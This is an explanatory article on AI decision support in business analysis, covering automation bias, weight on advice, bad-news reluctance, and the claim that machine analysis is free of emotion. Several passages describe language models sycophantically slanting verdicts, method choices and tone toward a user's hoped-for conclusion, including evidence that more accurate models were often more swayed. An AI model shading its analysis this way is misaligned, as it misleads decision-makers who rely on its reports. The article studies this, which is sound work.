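# AI decision support in business analysis: over-reliance and the claim that machines judge without emotion

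## What AI decision support does in business analysis, and how reliance on it is measured

AI decision-support software gives estimates, summaries or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Sales forecasting and credit scoring programs are old examples. Newer tools run on large language models ("models" for short), AI systems trained on text that answer in words and can often write and run data analysis code. A manager can give a model a spreadsheet, ask in plain English why margins fell last quarter, and get a chart, an explanation and a suggested action.

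People disagree about how AI decision support affects business judgement. Some hold that software will report findings that an employee would soften to protect a career or friendships. Others hold that managers accept the software's errors, or that they follow its advice only when it agrees with them. Comparing these positions requires separating what the tool's output contains from how far a person's judgement moves towards it. Researchers have fairly settled terms for how people respond to the output, most of them older than language models.

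Business use of AI is common, but estimates vary widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, most often to generate text. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for only 1.5 hours on average. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, put regular use at nearly nine in ten organisations, and half of its respondents said that AI helps them make better decisions. The OECD figure for 2025 is far lower, at 20.2% of firms, up from 8.7% in 2023. Yotzov and colleagues note that published adoption rates differ by more than a factor of ten, and say that samples and question wording make adoption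 difficult to measure.

None of these figures shows how often managers follow a tool's advice, or whether the advice was any good. *AI Decision Bias Risk Among European Managers* (Radu, 2026) classed 30.9% of European managers as high-risk, meaning that they have decision-making power and rely heavily on digital technology. But it used survey data from 2022 and 2023 and counted four or more hours of internet use a day as heavy reliance, so the figure is very weak evidence of how much managers rely on AI.

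### Scoring models and language models

The AI outputs that matter for business analysis are forecasts (next quarter's demand), scores (an employee's performance, a borrower's risk of default), analyses of data sets, summaries of long documents, and recommendations. Tony Bader, a technology executive writing in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), describes software that gives a recruiter a shortlist of candidates, a lender a risk score for each applicant, and a purchasing head a ranking of possible suppliers. A person still signs off on each outcome, but Bader argues that much of the choosing happened earlier, when the software ranked the options, left some out and set one as the default. He argues from examples rather than data, but the mechanism is easy to recognise, and it means that a person can rely on a tool without consciously accepting advice.

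These outputs come from two different kinds of machine. One is a fixed scoring model, a formula whose weights somebody set or estimated in advance. A credit model, for example, might add points for years of trading and subtract points for late payments. The same inputs always give the same score, and the credit officer's preferred answer is not one of the inputs. People can still influence the outcome by choosing which figures to enter or by ignoring the score, but neither changes the formula.

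A language model's input includes the user's request, so the wording affects which data the analysis uses, which comparison it makes, which caveats it includes and how it phrases the result. An analyst might attach the same spreadsheet to "Can this product recover?" and "Show me how this product can recover", but the second is a directional prompt, which reveals the conclusion the user hopes for. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its output towards what the user seems to believe or want.

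Some shifts of this kind are justified. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of the financial advice that language models give, uses the example of a client's stated tolerance for risk. If the client's attitude to risk ought to affect the advice, and the client's answer is evidence of that attitude, then the advice should change with the answer. How much it should change is an open question. As a benchmark, the audit uses a simple linear rule that calculates the share to hold in stocks from the client's circumstances and an estimate of the client's attitude. It uses an estimate rather than the raw answer because a single answer is a noisy measure. The same reasoning applies in business. A forecast should change when a manager mentions that a new distributor signed last week, but how much the team has put into the product is almost no evidence for changing it.

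Language models are also harder to judge as advisers than a single-purpose scoring model, which an analyst can check against its record. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on others that look simpler. A good answer about one spreadsheet is therefore weaker evidence that the next answer will be good when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a human analyst.

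### Estimate, verdict, tone and recommendation

A director might ask an AI tool whether a loss-making product line, which she launched and hopes to keep, can recover. The tool's answer has up to four parts.

The estimate is the number the analysis produces, such as a 20% chance that the line breaks even within two years. The verdict is the conclusion drawn from that number, such as "recovery is unlikely". The tone is the wording used to express both. It might be blunt, or open with praise for the line's loyal customers and mention "a challenging path to profitability" in the fourth paragraph. There may also be a recommendation to close the line, keep it, or fund it for another six months and then review it.

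The same estimate can lead to different verdicts and recommendations. A 20% chance of recovery supports both "recovery is unlikely" and "recovery is possible", but a reader in a hurry will remember those two verdicts very differently. A recommendation also depends on what closure would cost and how much risk the company can bear, so two competent analysts could agree on the 20% and disagree about the six months of funding without either making a mistake.

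A forecasting program supplies only the estimate, and a person writes the rest, so any softening comes from that person. A language model can supply all four parts in one reply, so softening can enter at any of them, and a check on the arithmetic would miss most of it. The claim that machine analysis is free of emotion is therefore several claims. A model could keep its 20% figure the same whatever the director wrote and still give her a kinder verdict because she sounded worried. The 20% figure is an uncomfortable finding for the director because it threatens her plans and standing, which gives her reason to prefer the kinder verdict.

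### Automation bias

Research on over-reliance on machines began in aviation. By the mid-1990s, flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, diagnosing malfunctions and recommending decisions as well as flying the plane (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*). The aviation industry had introduced these aids to reduce human error. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, asked whether the aids also caused new errors, and they called the resulting pattern of errors automation bias.

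Automation bias now generally means the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. The original definition, from a 1998 study of airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That definition describes people who stop looking for information, whereas Radu describes people who favour the machine even when better information is available to them. The two problems would need different remedies, since a person who never opened the sales report needs a reason to open it, while a person who read it and sided with the tool anyway needs a better idea of how often the tool is wrong.

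Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, a purchasing manager might approve an automated recommendation to reorder 5,000 units of a seasonal item even though a warehouse report in her inbox shows 4,000 unsold. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a tool that flags customers likely to default might work from annual accounts and so fail to flag a large customer that has paid later every month since spring. Because no flag appears, the credit controller does not open the payment records, and the company ships another order on credit.

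*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how researchers can measure reliance on an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates worked through a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid gave no alert for six of the events and a wrong instruction for six others. The correct answer was always on the screen because the gauges and map were always accurate. Participants with the aid knew this, and they knew that the aid could fail.

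People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people who had never had an aid. Because people miss some events even without an aid, only the difference between the groups can be attributed to it. Commission errors can't be compared this way, because people without the aid received no wrong instructions to follow. Participants with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23.1% followed all six.

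Despite these errors, the aid improved performance overall in the experiment. Participants who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it, because the gain on the many events where the aid was right outweighed the new errors. Participants also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still followed it on most of the events it got wrong, which is a good reason not to measure reliance by asking people how much they trust a tool. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds, though this is a correlation among 39 people.

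The experiment shows that a useful aid can cause errors that would not otherwise occur, but it cannot be used to estimate how often that happens in a finance department. The students watched gauges for over an hour with a joystick in one hand, while a manager with a forecast usually has time to think.

### Four outcomes of advice

An AI's advice can be right or wrong, and the person can accept or reject it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the term "correct AI reliance" for accepting right advice and "correct self-reliance" for rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

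| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct AI reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

A commission error is over-reliance that leads to action. Omission errors fit the table less neatly because the tool gave no advice to accept, but one can treat its silence as a message that all is well. Under-reliance is related to algorithm aversion, the much-studied rejection of an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

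The table shows why an acceptance rate alone tells us little about reliance. If a tool makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right, two managers can each accept 90 with very different results. The first rejects only the ten wrong recommendations and makes no mistakes. The second accepts all ten wrong recommendations and rejects ten right ones, making twenty mistakes.

Filling in the table requires knowing which advice was right. Experimenters know because they chose the questions, but a company often never finds out. If the director closes her product line, nobody will learn whether it would have recovered. If she keeps it and it fails, that doesn't show that a 20% forecast of recovery was correct, because failure would also have been more likely than recovery under a 40% forecast. Judging a tool that gives probabilities requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

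### Weight on advice

Numerical forecasts allow a finer measure than accept or reject. In what psychologists call the judge-advisor system, a person makes a first estimate, receives advice, and then gives a final estimate. Weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

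Say a manager first forecasts sales of 100 units, sees the tool's forecast of 140, and settles on 130. The manager has moved 30 of the 40 units toward the tool's forecast, so the weight of advice is 30/40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, 0.5 means the final forecast is the average of the two, and 1 means the manager fully adopted the tool's forecast. The weight can exceed 1 if someone overshoots the advice, or fall below 0 if they move away from it. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and unstable when the two are close.

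Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that respondents tended to give their own opinion more weight than a human adviser's. A weight of 0.75 looks high by comparison, but people's usual behaviour is a poor guide to how much weight they should give advice. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, judge the right weight by expected accuracy, and note that in most situations averaging the two estimates had done better than trying to pick the better one.

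A model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) implies a formula for the deserved weight. In the formula, r is the variance of the person's own errors divided by the variance of the adviser's errors. If the two sets of errors are independent, the best estimate puts a weight of r/(1 + r) on the advice. When both are equally accurate, r is 1 and the weight is 0.5. A manager whose forecasts typically miss by 35 units, with a tool that typically misses by 20, has an r of about 3 and should move about three-quarters of the way toward the tool's forecast. If the two error figures were swapped, the deserved weight would drop to about 0.25, and the same move from 100 to 130 would be heavy over-reliance.

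A high weight on advice is a bias only if the advice did not justify it. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, r stands for what the person believes about the adviser's precision, and that belief can be too high or too low. A single outcome cannot show whether the weight was justified. If sales come in at 138, the manager's revision cut the error from 38 units to 8, and if they come in at 95, it raised the error from 5 units to 35, but the weight was equally reasonable in both cases. If the manager and the tool both extrapolate from last year's sales, their forecasts are not independent. Both will reflect whatever was unusual about that year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

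Liu and Sinchaisri also measured the weight participants put on advice in an online forecasting game. Sixty-nine participants, who took part for a university course, played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They then saw a figure labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The experimenters had set all the figures in advance, without using a live AI. The average weight on advice was 0.38 for the city's system, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert.

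A second calculation on the same rounds gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which reverses the order. It fitted one weight to all the rounds pooled together, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. For example, if someone moves 2 units towards advice that is 10 away (a weight of 0.2) and later moves 70 units towards advice that is 100 away (0.7), the average of the two weights is 0.45, but the pooled method gives about 0.70. The uncertainty intervals around Liu and Sinchaisri's pooled figures overlap heavily, so neither calculation shows that people preferred one source. Weights from different studies may not be comparable if they were calculated differently.

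In that first part of the game, the average error fell from 69.4 before the advice to 45.6 after it, so participants were generally right to revise their estimates. The weight also covers only advice that people have seen. In later rounds, participants had to type in a code to get the personal assistant's figure, and 20 of the 69 never did. A company could find that its managers give a tool's forecasts reasonable weight and miss that a third of them never open it.

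For choices between options, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes a cruder measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the tool's. Neither measure captures the effect of the tool's tone. The director might give the tool's 20% figure full weight and still come away thinking her product line has a future because the surrounding paragraphs were encouraging.

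Some evidence suggests that the words around an AI's answer influence people separately from the answer itself. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then reconsider some of them with a language model's help. In one of the four experiments, some participants discussed the question with the model, while others saw only a fixed line stating the model's answer. The discussion changed people's answers substantially more than the fixed line did. The models were instructed to argue for an assigned answer, which office tools normally are not, so the effect may differ in size in business use. Still, a dashboard score is much closer to the fixed line, while a manager who questions a language model about a forecast is having a discussion like the one in the experiment.

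## The case that machine analysis is less emotional than human judgement

The case for machine analysis starts from research showing that feelings and self-interest affect what employees tell their superiors, how long managers fund a failing project and how they rate their staff. Machines have neither feelings nor self-interest. In an article from Cambridge Judge Business School, the behavioural economist Lucia Reisch says that "formulas tend to do better than people do", because algorithms may be more consistent and can in principle be free of cognitive biases, though only if the data they learn from are unbiased. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, note that language models have no career incentive to find a surprising result and no theory of their own to defend.

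### Reluctance to pass on bad news

The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment in which the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people hold back news because it is bad. Participants thought they were there to compare deodorants. Some overheard that a man called Glen Lester should call home immediately because there was very bad news for him, while others heard that the news was very good. When Lester walked in, nine participants with good news gave him the full message at once, compared with two with bad news. The rest of the bad-news group were more likely to tell him to call home without mentioning what kind of news it was. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages".

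The participants had no connection with Lester's news, and the design excluded any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. Propaganda for Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014), a summary by psychology students, reports that nearly all of them eventually passed on the request to call, but some still left out that the news was bad after Lester said he was anxious about it. The equivalent in a company is a late message telling the director only that she might want to look at the third-quarter figures.

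People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they never meet the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad when the message was important, except in Madrid. The kind of news made no difference when the message was unimportant.

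Researchers disagree about why people hesitate to deliver bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give people their test results. Participants were slower to deliver bad results than good ones when they believed the test-taker could see them, but delivered both at the same speed when they believed they were out of sight, so the hesitation seems to be a display of tact. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), an experiment with 165 pairs of women, also suggested that people are protecting their image.

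Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found instead that fear of distressing a friend predicted students' reluctance to tell them an exam result far better than fear of blame did. The students imagined that they had accidentally seen a result that a close friend wanted to know. Their average reluctance to tell was 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Reluctance was about the same whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. But these were imagined reactions to a friend, and an employee facing a director probably has more reason to worry about blame.

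Another scenario study, with 275 students, is closer to workplace conditions. *A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* varied how much the messenger depended on the recipient. Students who depended heavily on the recipient were less likely than the others to pass on bad news and more likely to pass on good news. If the same holds at work, the people with the most power over others' careers, who also make the largest decisions, will hear the least bad news.

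In a hierarchy, the message may pass through several people. In a 1986 study summarised by The Decision Lab, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani listed four ways it can change on the way up: employees pass on only some of what they receive, stress some parts and shorten others, withhold useful information, or alter the content. They surveyed over 300 employees of a large public utility and found less distortion where people trusted their supervisor and felt supported, so the problem is partly one of management. The Decision Lab also describes the physicist Richard Feynman's inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster. Engineers put the chance of engine failure at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while the head of NASA put it at 1 in 100,000. Softening at each level could explain the gap, but senior managers might instead have made their own estimate in another way.

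### Escalating commitment

People who have backed a project may also misjudge it before they report on it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a manager with research and development money to invest. Some chose which of two divisions should receive it, while others took over after somebody else had chosen. Both groups then learned that the investment had gone well or badly, and decided how much more to give.

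A struggling division might need more money, so investing more in it is not necessarily a mistake. The important comparison is therefore between managers who made the original decision and managers who inherited it. The division's prospects do not depend on who chose it, so both should invest the same amount. Staw found that students committed the most money when they had chosen the investment themselves and it had failed. The usual explanation is self-justification, meaning that investing more lets people keep believing their first decision was right.

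Later attempts to repeat the result have had at best partial success. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one failure from 2021 and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. The director who launched the loss-making product line may well be reluctant to close it, but the experimental evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that her staff will be slow to tell her it is failing.

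### Leniency in performance ratings

Leniency bias means rating people higher than their performance justifies. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) cites earlier research that found 60 to 70% of employees receive one of the top two grades on five-point scales. At the drug company Merck in the 1980s, the vast majority of employees were in the top five of thirteen grades.

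Managers sometimes inflate ratings deliberately, to help someone or avoid an argument. Golman and Bhatia show mathematically that a manager who wants to be accurate can inflate them too, if she is unsure how good each employee is and feels worse about underrating people than about overrating them.

In their example, competence averages 50 among the staff, with a standard deviation of 8, and the measure of performance has a random error with a standard deviation of 6. An employee called Barry scores 60. Some of that is probably luck, so the best estimate of his competence lies closer to the average:

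best estimate = 50 + (60 − 50) × 8² / (8² + 6²) = 56.4

The manager considers underrating Barry six times as bad as overrating him by the same amount. The rating that minimises her expected regret is 61.5, which is 5.1 points above the best estimate of his competence and has a six-in-seven chance of being too high. Bob, who scores 40, has a best estimate of 43.6 and receives a rating of 48.7. His rating is 8.7 points above his score, while Barry's is only 1.5 points above, so the weaker employee benefits more.

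A program would give Barry 56.4 and Bob 43.6 if its developers weighted errors in both directions equally. If a company instead penalised the program six times as heavily for underrating people, it would add the same 5.1 points without any sympathy for Bob.

Sympathy does not always make ratings worse. In an online experiment with 780 people, reported in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2023), some participants typed out text from hard-to-read images, and others acted as supervisors and rated them after seeing part of their work. For the same observed work, supervisors gave higher ratings when the worker's pay depended on the rating, although the two were anonymous and would never deal with each other again. Paying supervisors for accuracy reduced this leniency. Contrary to their expectation, Kusterer and Sliwka found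 no sign that supervisors who shared money more generously in a separate task were more lenient. The generous supervisors took longer over their ratings, which were more accurate on average.

### Disagreement between judges

Two people with no stake in a case can still judge it differently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise", and distinguish it from bias, which pushes judgements in a particular direction. If three credit officers put the same borrower's risk of default at 5%, 10% and 20%, at least two of them are wrong, and the borrower's terms depend on which officer assesses the file.

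Data analysis is noisy too. Allen and Peterson describe a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 research teams analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slightly negative association, to 2.93, nearly triple the odds. The range followed from technical decisions, such as which other variables to take into account, and was not explained by expertise or prior beliefs. Nobody knew the true answer, so some of the disagreement may have been reasonable.

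A single judge can also be inconsistent. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, explain that an interviewer may give past achievements heavy weight for one candidate and little for the next. Researchers can estimate the interviewer's average weights from earlier judgements and turn them into a formula. Studies have repeatedly found that such a formula predicts outcomes better than the interviewer's own judgement.

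The formula reproduces the interviewer's average preferences, including any unreasonable ones. It predicts better than the interviewer only because it applies those preferences in the same way to every candidate. A machine can therefore outperform a person by being consistent, even if it is no fairer or more detached.

### Fixed rules compared with expert judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared formulas with experts in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In the clinical method, a person considers the information informally, perhaps with colleagues, while the mechanical method combines it using a fixed procedure such as an equation. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons on a wide range of subjects and concluded that the mechanical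 method was almost always at least as good.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones. The mechanical method was substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. It had no substantial advantage in the rest, but a formula that only equals an expert may still be worth using because it is cheaper.

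Kuncel and colleagues looked at decisions closer to business, combining 17 studies of hiring, promotion, training and university admissions. Formulas' predictions of job performance had an average correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, compared with 0.28 for experts' predictions. The gap was narrower for later promotion, at 0.42 against 0.36. In many of the studies, the experts knew the job and the organisation and had information that the formula lacked. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information about candidates and worse at combining it.

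A correlation of 0.44 means the formula accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in performance. For two of the five outcomes, the formula's advantage disappeared under the strictest correction for overfitting, where a formula fits the quirks of one sample and so predicts less well in the next. The measure of job performance was often a supervisor's rating. If supervisors inflate everyone's rating equally, the correlations stay the same, but if they favour some people, a formula that predicts the ratings well is partly predicting favouritism.

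Critics of formulas argue that an expert can adjust when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence for this in hiring, where the main elements of a job have stayed fairly stable for decades, and that an expert who does see a change can adjust the formula's weights. Their reply is convincing for hiring but less so for sales forecasting, where a competitor's price cut can make the relationships in last year's data useless within a week.

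### Language models in forecasting and strategy

The evidence on language models is newer and more limited. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a 2024 simulation of the car industry by Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir, Shaz Ansari and a colleague, in which generative AI acted as chief executive. With good and timely data, the AI was faster than people at designing high-performing products, controlling costs and responding to market movements. When conditions changed unexpectedly, the AI executives failed. The researchers attributed this to a focus on short-term growth and profit, whereas human executives had kept some flexibility. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so neither result is a reliable guide to how a current model would perform.

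The school's article also describes a pilot study, co-written by Reisch, in which language models predicted the effects of food policies very accurately. The study did not compare the models with human experts, so it gives no reason to prefer a model to a person. Allen and Peterson cite two papers from 2025 and 2026 in which language models outperformed people on important strategic tasks. They also cite work from 2018 on machines outperforming human judgement in prediction, but it predates language models that could do this sort of task and belongs with the evidence for statistical rules.

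These studies measure accuracy. Allen and Peterson distinguish accuracy from integrity, which they define as whether a conclusion stays the same when someone adds an irrelevant hint about the desired answer. They point out that no major benchmark directly tests integrity. A model could beat human executives in a simulation and still change its analysis for a director who hopes for good news, because the simulation doesn't include such a director.

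### Why a machine might report what employees will not

Suppose an analyst calculates that a director's product line has a 20% chance of recovery. He has to report this to the director, who decides his bonus. He may also have supported the launch two years ago, and he eats lunch with the team that would lose their jobs. Research on bad news, escalation and leniency suggests that each of these pressures could lead him to soften the figure. Software calculating the same figure would have none of these motives.

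Some evidence suggests that people report bad news more candidly at a distance. Dibble cites a 1999 study by Sussman and Sproull in which people who delivered bad news by email gave a fuller and less distorted account than those who used more direct channels, presumably because they felt less threatened. An AI tool offers more distance than email does. The director can ask it about the product line with nobody watching her reaction, and the answer doesn't pass through the levels of management where Fulk and Mani found that messages change.

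She gets this benefit only if she reads the output herself. If the analyst runs the tool and chooses which parts to forward, he has the same reasons to soften the result as before. Softening it may even be easier, since he can run the analysis several times and send the version he likes best.

### Three meanings of "less emotionally charged"

People who describe machine analysis as less emotional may mean that the analyst has no personal stake in the answer, that the wording is calm, or that the conclusion does not change under irrelevant pressure. These properties can occur separately, but evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

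The research on people supports the claim about personal stakes. Careers, friendships and past decisions can distort what people conclude and report, and a machine has none of these. But the research doesn't show that a machine's conclusions are stable, because things other than personal stakes can also change a conclusion.

An analyst can have no stake in an answer and still let the request determine it. For example, a temporary analyst on his last day might know he will never see the director again and not care what happens to the product line. If she asks him, "Show me how this product can recover," he might still find the most favourable comparison and write two pages about recovery, because he takes the request as a description of the job.

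Research on human analysts supports this. Allen and Peterson cite a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who found that having a hypothesis in mind leads people to give more weight to evidence that fits it, even when they have no particular interest in confirming it. The 29 research teams also had little to gain from any particular answer, yet they disagreed widely. In both cases, people's conclusions depended on how they approached the problem.

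People with a stake in a result can still reach a stable conclusion. An accountant may dread telling the board about a loss and still report it to the penny. In Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, supervisors who cared more about other people's pay gave more accurate ratings.

Calm wording is the easiest of these properties to observe and the least informative. The calm sentence "The line retains meaningful recovery potential" could accompany an estimate of 20% or 60%. An angry email from a warehouse manager about 4,000 unsold units may be entirely correct. A calm tone can also make a slanted verdict more persuasive, because readers may take the tone as a sign of impartiality.

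### Why results for fixed rules do not automatically apply to language models

A fixed scoring rule has no personal stake, and its conclusions do not change under pressure because the user's hopes are not among its inputs. Much of the confidence that machines judge without emotion comes from seventy years of research on such rules.

Like a fixed rule, a language model has no personal stake in the result. But someone sets the rule's choices in advance, such as which months to include, while the model makes them after reading the user's request. Several options may be defensible for each choice, so a model that favours the more hopeful one each time can reach a hopeful conclusion without any arithmetic errors.

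Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers. Allen and Peterson point out that if raters sometimes prefer answers that match their expectations, the training may reward the model for picking up what a user expects. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model having feelings about the outcome. The model has no ambition or friendships, but the preferences of thousands of raters may influence its answers in a similar way.

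A more able model could be either more or less easily swayed by hints about which conclusion is wanted. Allen and Peterson argue that an analyst who knows only one method cannot choose a method to suit a conclusion, while a more skilled analyst sees several defensible methods and is also better at guessing which conclusion would be welcome. But good analysis partly consists of ignoring what is irrelevant, so a more able model might recognise a hint and disregard it. Developers also train models to resist manipulation, which might help them resist milder pressure too. In Allen and Peterson's own tests on fourteen models, the most accurate were often the most easily swayed.

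Language models may also lack the consistency of a fixed rule. Most business tools built on them choose each word partly at random, so two analysts who send the same question and spreadsheet can get different analyses. Formulas do better than interviewers largely because they treat every case alike, and a company cannot assume that a language model does so.

Using the model to write and run a fixed rule can recover some of that consistency. Before anyone sees a result, the director's company could decide and record which data to use, which comparison to make and what chance of recovery would justify further funding. Her hopes would then have no more effect on the estimate than on a credit score. If the model also writes the report, though, her wording can still affect its verdict and tone.

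## The case that managers trust AI advice too readily

A manager who asks for an analysis usually doesn't know enough to tell whether it is right, so she looks for signs of expertise, such as detail, clear organisation and confidence. These signs are fairly reliable for human analysts, because people struggle to write several fluent pages about a market they know little about. A language model can write fluently at that length about almost anything, so fluency is much weaker evidence that its answer is right.

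Checking the analysis would help, but it takes time, and managers often use the tool to save time. Suppose an uncaught error costs $3,000, and a check catches half of all errors but takes an hour worth $100. If the tool gets 5% of its analyses wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $75 on average, so it makes sense to skip it. If the error rate is 30%, a check saves $450 on average and is well worth the hour.

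The manager therefore needs to know how often the tool fails on this kind of question. Its record on other kinds may mislead her, because a model can do well on one task and badly on another that seems no harder. A manager who has seen a tool write twenty good market summaries may assume a 5% error rate on a different kind of question, where the true rate is 30%.

People who worry about over-reliance conclude that errors get through because the output looks expert and checking it seems unnecessary. To support this conclusion, the evidence has to show that the advice was wrong given the information available at the time, that people adopted it, and that they would have done better without it. Showing that people change their minds after consulting a model isn't enough, since people take advice so that it can inform their decisions.

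### Managers forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. They published the results in *Harvard Business Review* as *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*.

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that participants saw a chart of Nvidia's recent price, which had risen sharply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the stock with peers in small groups, without AI, and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

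Both groups started with similar expectations. After consulting ChatGPT, participants raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their first, while the peer group's were more accurate. The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, since a forecast such as $150.25 implies more precision than anyone can have about next month's price. Decimals became more common after participants consulted ChatGPT and less common after they talked to peers.

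No group made a second forecast without consulting either ChatGPT or peers. The experiment can therefore show that the two had different effects, but not how much of the $5.11 rise came from ChatGPT. If people left alone with the chart would have raised their forecasts by $3, then ChatGPT added only $2.11 and the discussions subtracted $5.20. In that case, the result would be stronger evidence of the value of talking to colleagues than of the danger of consulting a model.

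The accuracy result is weaker still, because it rests on the price of one stock over one month. Recruiting more managers would measure the average revision more precisely, but they would all be forecasting the same price. In a different month, the ChatGPT users might have been more accurate.

Research on language models' share-price forecasts gives a better reason to think the advice was poor. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave models past returns and price charts and asked for short-term forecasts. Individual stocks' returns tend to reverse, but the models' forecasts extended recent trends. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges of likely returns were too narrow. Green, a finance professor, said in a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) that changing the prompt only modestly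 reduced the models' reliance on past trends, despite their demonstrable knowledge of such biases.

ChatGPT's advice about a stock that had been rising sharply was therefore probably too optimistic. But language models do not make every financial forecast more optimistic. *Can ChatGPT reduce human financial analysts' optimistic biases?* (2024) compared ChatGPT's forecasts of large Chinese companies' financial performance with human analysts' forecasts and the actual results, and found that ChatGPT could correct the analysts' optimism. A manager who relied on it for this might have improved her forecasts.

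Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. ChatGPT may have projected Nvidia's past rise into the future, and its detailed, confident answers may have persuaded managers to trust it over their own judgement. They also suggest that its lack of emotion did harm, because it lacked the wariness people feel when they see a soaring price. In the discussions, managers may have moderated extreme forecasts to avoid looking naive.

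If the last two explanations are right, feelings and social pressure are sometimes useful. The fear of embarrassment that leads an employee to soften bad news may also stop them from repeating an overly optimistic forecast. But the experiment varied only whom people consulted, so it can't separate these explanations. The version of ChatGPT used in the experiment also had no live market data, which many current tools can look up.

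The average revision doesn't show how heavily managers relied on ChatGPT either. If ChatGPT suggested a price $6 above a manager's first forecast and she raised her forecast by $5, her weight on its advice was 0.83. If it suggested a price $50 above her first forecast, the same $5 increase gives a weight of only 0.1. The experiment clearly shows that managers changed their opinions, but it is only suggestive evidence that they deferred to wrong advice.

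### Consultants and a case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released as a working paper in 2023, left much less doubt about whether the AI was wrong, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a business case with a known answer that the model would miss. The study involved 758 consultants at the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time.

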